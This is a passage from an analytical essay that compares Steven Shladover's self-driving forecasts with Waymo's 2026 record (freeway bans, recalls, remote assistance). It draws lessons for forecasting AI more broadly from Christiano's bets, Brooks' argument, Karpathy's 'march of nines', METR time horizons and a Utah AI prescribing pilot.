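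The last three are the most telling because they came after Waymo released a software update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars entered lanes marked off with cones a few days after the update. In another incident that week, a Waymo tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

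Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Its spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then halted freeway trips in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among them. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering the closed-lane fault, but it had not finished a remedy by the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

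A second recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. By January 2026, federal investigators were looking into cases where the cars had passed stopped buses, and the company had already released a software fix. In November the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened another inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

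The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the company's troubles to new and unexpected situations that its cars have no script for. That describes the long tail, and it fits the case of the officer who disappeared from view. It fits the other cases less well, because roadworks and school buses are ordinary parts of American driving, and Waymo's engineers certainly knew about both. The cars usually handled them but occasionally failed, and the company twice released a fix that didn't stop the problem. These failures are closer to the software faults that worried Shladover most.

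The cars also still need human help. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would ask for advice about every six days. Level 4 allows this because the car still does the driving. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now a larger fleet needs proportionally more help.

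### Level 5

No system can drive everywhere. Domonoske and Schmitz (2026) report in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that robotaxis have arrived "but only in some cities". Waymo's cars currently can't use the freeways in those cities. Shladover was plainly right that Level 5 was nowhere near ready in 2016, and Musk was wrong to claim the opposite.

The past ten years can't show that Shladover's date of 2075 for Level 5 was a better forecast than 2035 or 2050, because all three dates are still in the future as of December 2026.

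His test is also extremely strict. Suppose that by 2045 robotaxis serve every American city and nearly every highway, stopping only for blizzards, floods and unmapped tracks. Most people who wanted a driverless ride could get one, but the forecast that no car could yet drive "in every situation" would still be correct. A city planner or taxi driver who had assumed driverless cars wouldn't matter until 2075 would have made a serious mistake, although Shladover's Level 4 forecast should have warned them against it.

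The speed at which the restrictions disappear is a better guide to the date. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service across five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It is also opening new cities within months, whereas Phoenix took years. But the company has had to withdraw from freeways twice, and its success in mostly warm cities is weak evidence of how its cars would handle snow or remote roads.

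Shladover's concerns have changed little. *Autonomy Then and Now*, Perrone's interview with him for the DRIVEN show, covered his 50 years of work on automated vehicles, including the industry's unmet promises, rare but serious risks, and what safe driverless systems would still require. The events of 2026 give him good grounds for those concerns. But Waymo cut injury crashes far faster than its early data suggested, which makes his forecast of 2075 look more likely to be too late than too early. The weakest part of the forecast is his remark that Level 5 might come sooner, "but not by much".

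## What does the case show about forecasting other AI capabilities?

Shladover seems to have had little influence on the debate about when AI will match people at most kinds of work. A search for his name turns up no well-known argument in that debate that relies on his forecasts. Writers who use self-driving cars as evidence usually cite Elon Musk or the carmakers. Rinehart (2024), for example, recalled that he used to quote Musk's predictions about cars to show that AI hype was overblown. Melanie Mitchell began *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) with the driverless cars that people had promised for 2020. The lessons these writers draw are still relevant to Shladover's forecasts, because he had given much the same reasons for caution.

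### Company dates and expert opinion

Many people conclude from self-driving that forecasters should distrust the dates AI companies give. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, wrote that the mood in AI felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018", the year Waymo's order for up to 62,000 minivans had excited him. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Rodney Brooks likening the hubris about driverless cars to the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

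Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times because everyone disagreed with him. That April he put the probability at 60%, and by 2018 he had lowered it to under 50%. He lost the bet because Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted at the deadline.

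In 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40% on the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject and had given too little weight to obstacles that experts knew about but couldn't easily explain. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology was mature enough that the exact date depended on chance events, such as the pandemic's effect on ride hailing.

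Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, about two years and seven months after Christiano's deadline, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). A strict judge might choose a later date, because the first rides in the four newest cities were by invitation only, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Some of Christiano's bets also required the cars to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) put the first Texas zones at 25 to 60 square miles, in cities that each cover more than 300. When Christiano conceded in 2023, he gave a new median of two and a half years for ten large cities, or about January 2026, which was close.

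He also disputed the idea that everyone had been too optimistic. Most of the people he talked to in technology, universities and the self-driving industry were sceptical in 2016, and the three who worked on the cars thought 50% was crazy. He traced the impression of optimism to Musk, vague headlines and company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify. If he is right, the record is a reason to distrust executives' announcements, but gives little reason to distrust engineers. His sample was small and informal, though, and some insiders were optimistic. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence.

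AI insiders tend to be more optimistic about their field than self-driving insiders were about theirs. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. The AGI researchers he most respected thought that was too low, whereas people in the self-driving industry had tended to think 30% was too high for his ten cities. Following the experts would therefore have made someone cautious about cars and much less cautious about AI. The AI researchers' optimism is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of them work for companies that benefit from it, but the self-driving experts' mistake is not a good reason to dismiss it.

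### Choosing a sceptic with hindsight

Shladover stands out partly because people can pick him after seeing how the promises for 2020 turned out. With enough experts giving different dates, some were bound to look wise by 2026. His success proves little unless someone also scores his contemporaries, including engineers who were just as cautious about technologies that then arrived quickly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) would be a place to start, since it asked a large sample of AI experts when they expected practical applications and the automation of various jobs.

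Others shared Shladover's scepticism. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Gary Marcus says he warned about edge cases dozens of times and was "by no means the only one". In Crooked Timber's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), a former enthusiast admits that many of his commenters had been right. He had taken successful desert trials as a sign that the problem was nearly solved, when only the easiest part had been solved.

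A single missed date is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one forecaster had given Christiano's ten-city prediction a 60% chance of coming true and another had given it 10%. Its failure was then 40% likely if the first forecaster was right and 90% likely if the second was, a ratio of 2.25. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by about 69% to 31%. Christiano's dozen bets add little further evidence, because nearly all of them were about the same event.

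Recognising the right sceptic in advance is even harder. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasts and guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field's early optimism would have persuaded him at the time, but he wasn't confident. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. Shladover's date of 2075 is also somewhat imprecise, since he attached no probability to it.

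Siding with cautious forecasters would have worked well for driverless cars but badly for language models. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

### Is driving a lower bound on general intelligence?

Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), used driving to argue that AGI was far off. He reasoned that an AI with all of a person's abilities could certainly drive a car, but a self-driving car doesn't need all those abilities, so driving is "a lower bound on human level intelligence" and AGI can't come first. Urmson had just said that driverless cars would be slowly integrated into traffic over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long. Anyone who accepted Shladover's 2075 for Level 5 could use the same argument to put AGI later still.

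The logic is sound if AGI has to include driving, but the date is doubtful. A reader pointed Brooks to other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. The quotations fit the reader's interpretation at least as well, and the time a technology takes to start working differs from the time it takes to spread across a country's roads.

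The argument also works in reverse. If AGI could drive, any strong evidence that AGI is close is also evidence that Level 5 is close. Brooks assumed that the driving forecast was more reliable and adjusted the AGI forecast to fit. He may have been right in 2019, but that was a judgement about the evidence, because the argument itself doesn't show which forecast is more reliable.

More importantly, an AI system could transform science or the economy without being able to drive. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are, whereas abstract reasoning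 is recent. Christiano applied this to cars, arguing that driving could easily be as hard to automate as engineering or science, or harder.

Events in October 2026 support Shladover's view. No car could yet drive everywhere, but OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called the announcement the week's big news. ETH held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Many other results in computer science depended on the hypothesis. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one a month later.

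Brooks could fairly answer that a system that refutes a famous hypothesis but can't drive through a blizzard isn't AGI. That answer would save his argument but remove most of its interest, because forecasters could then infer very little from Level 5 about when AI will do particular things that matter.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an AI success in one area means success in others is near. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field according to which early AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else. A breakthrough in mathematics is likewise a poor guide to when AI will be able to drive in snow.

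### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, draws a different lesson from cars, that reliability comes slowly. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 that went perfectly. He thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time. He called the work of getting from a demonstration to a reliable product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

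This is a milder view than Shladover's comparison with Everest, in which the last nines of reliability are the hardest. If each nine takes the same amount of work, steady effort cuts the failure rate tenfold at regular intervals. On either view, an observer can learn very little from a good demonstration about when the product will be ready.

Karpathy thinks production software shares the problem, because one mistake could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He exempts "vibe coding", in which people let AI write casual programs and don't look closely at the code. Patel objected that much of the delay in self-driving came from working on basic perception and common sense, which current models already provide. If so, putting AI to work in a new field might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models already provide as much as Patel assumed.

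Christiano accepts that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much bigger than outsiders expect. But he thinks driving is an unusually bad guide to other work, because a driver makes a long series of quick decisions that can't be undone, while a software engineer can think, run tests and try again.

Retrying helps a lot when someone can check the result. If a system succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Mathematics suits this approach especially well. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Failed attempts at such a proof use computing time but hurt nobody.

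The sum is too optimistic outside mathematics, because a model often repeats its own mistakes and tests don't catch everything. In Karpathy's example of leaked Social Security numbers, the program seems to work until somebody attacks it. How far his lesson extends depends less on how serious a mistake is than on whether anyone can easily find it before it does harm.

### Twenty months or four

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, attempts to measure how much slower progress in driving has been. It uses a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

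For software and reasoning, METR took published scores on existing tests, estimated how long people need to answer the questions, and fitted a curve relating that time to the AI's chance of success. For driving, it used data that Tesla owners contributed through surveys and apps. An hour on the road without a disengagement (the driver taking over) counted as success at an hour-long task. METR converted miles into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

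Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software and reasoning doubled every 2 to 6 months. Someone who assumed that all of AI improves at the speed of Tesla's cars could therefore be badly wrong. Over five years, a 20-month doubling time gives three doublings, an eightfold improvement, while a 4-month doubling time gives 15 doublings, an improvement of about 33,000 times. The larger number shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it would turn a 100-minute horizon into about 27 years of full-time work, and the longest tasks in METR's original software tests took people 16 hours.

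The Tesla figure is shaky because, as METR acknowledges, owners may use the system mainly where they know it works well. METR considered it a bigger problem that Waymo was probably far ahead and didn't publish the data needed to include it. Waymo's early figures also suggest that no single rate of improvement describes self-driving. Waymo (2017) reported that safety-related disengagements fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles between 2015 and 2016, so the average distance between them doubled twice in a year. Shladover estimated a 9% improvement for the following year.

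The comparison also mixes data from real roads with test results. Driving was the only field in which METR had data from actual use, and it expects all tests to be easier than the corresponding work. Part of the gap between 20 months and 4 months may therefore come from the difference between real work and tests.

A system with a long horizon at 50% can also be far from dependable. METR's calculation for Tesla assumes a constant failure rate, λ, so the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). If the 50% horizon is T, then λ = ln 2 ÷ T, and the horizon at 99.9% is T × ln(1/0.999) ÷ ln 2, or about T/693. A 16-hour horizon at 50% therefore corresponds to about 83 seconds at 99.9%. The curve METR uses for software, with its typical slope, would give only about 20 seconds, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

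This supports Karpathy, but it also shows that the march of nines need not be slow. Raising the 99.9% horizon from 83 seconds to 16 hours takes about 9.4 doublings, which would take nearly 16 years at 20 months per doubling but just over three years at 4 months. Reliability in cars has risen slowly partly because the technology as a whole has improved slowly, and a field that improves five times as fast would gain the same nines in a fifth of the time.

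### When does AI have to be proved safe?

Shladover's argument about proving safety carries over best to medicine, where a mistake can injure someone and an authority must give permission first. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the terms described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a physician checks its decisions. The physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

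The short list works like a driverless car's operational design domain, and the stages resemble the way Waymo opens a city. The stages don't prove statistically that the system is safe. By the same 3/n rule that gives 275 million miles for cars, 500 patients without a serious error would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 0.6%. That rate would be alarming for a heart drug, but Utah can accept it because a poor choice of acne cream does little harm. Forecasters should therefore expect AI to enter medicine through low-risk decisions, and expect each riskier use to need more evidence.

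Most software doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. A company can release a coding assistant or a chatbot as soon as it thinks customers will want it, and fix faults later. OpenAI didn't need approval to publish its refutation either. The wait between a capability and its wide use can therefore be very short, and a forecast that added years for safety assurance, as Shladover reasonably did for cars, would be far too late. The delay returns when a bank wants to use the same model to approve loans, or a grid operator wants to use it to control a power station, because they have to answer to a regulator even if the model's developer does not.
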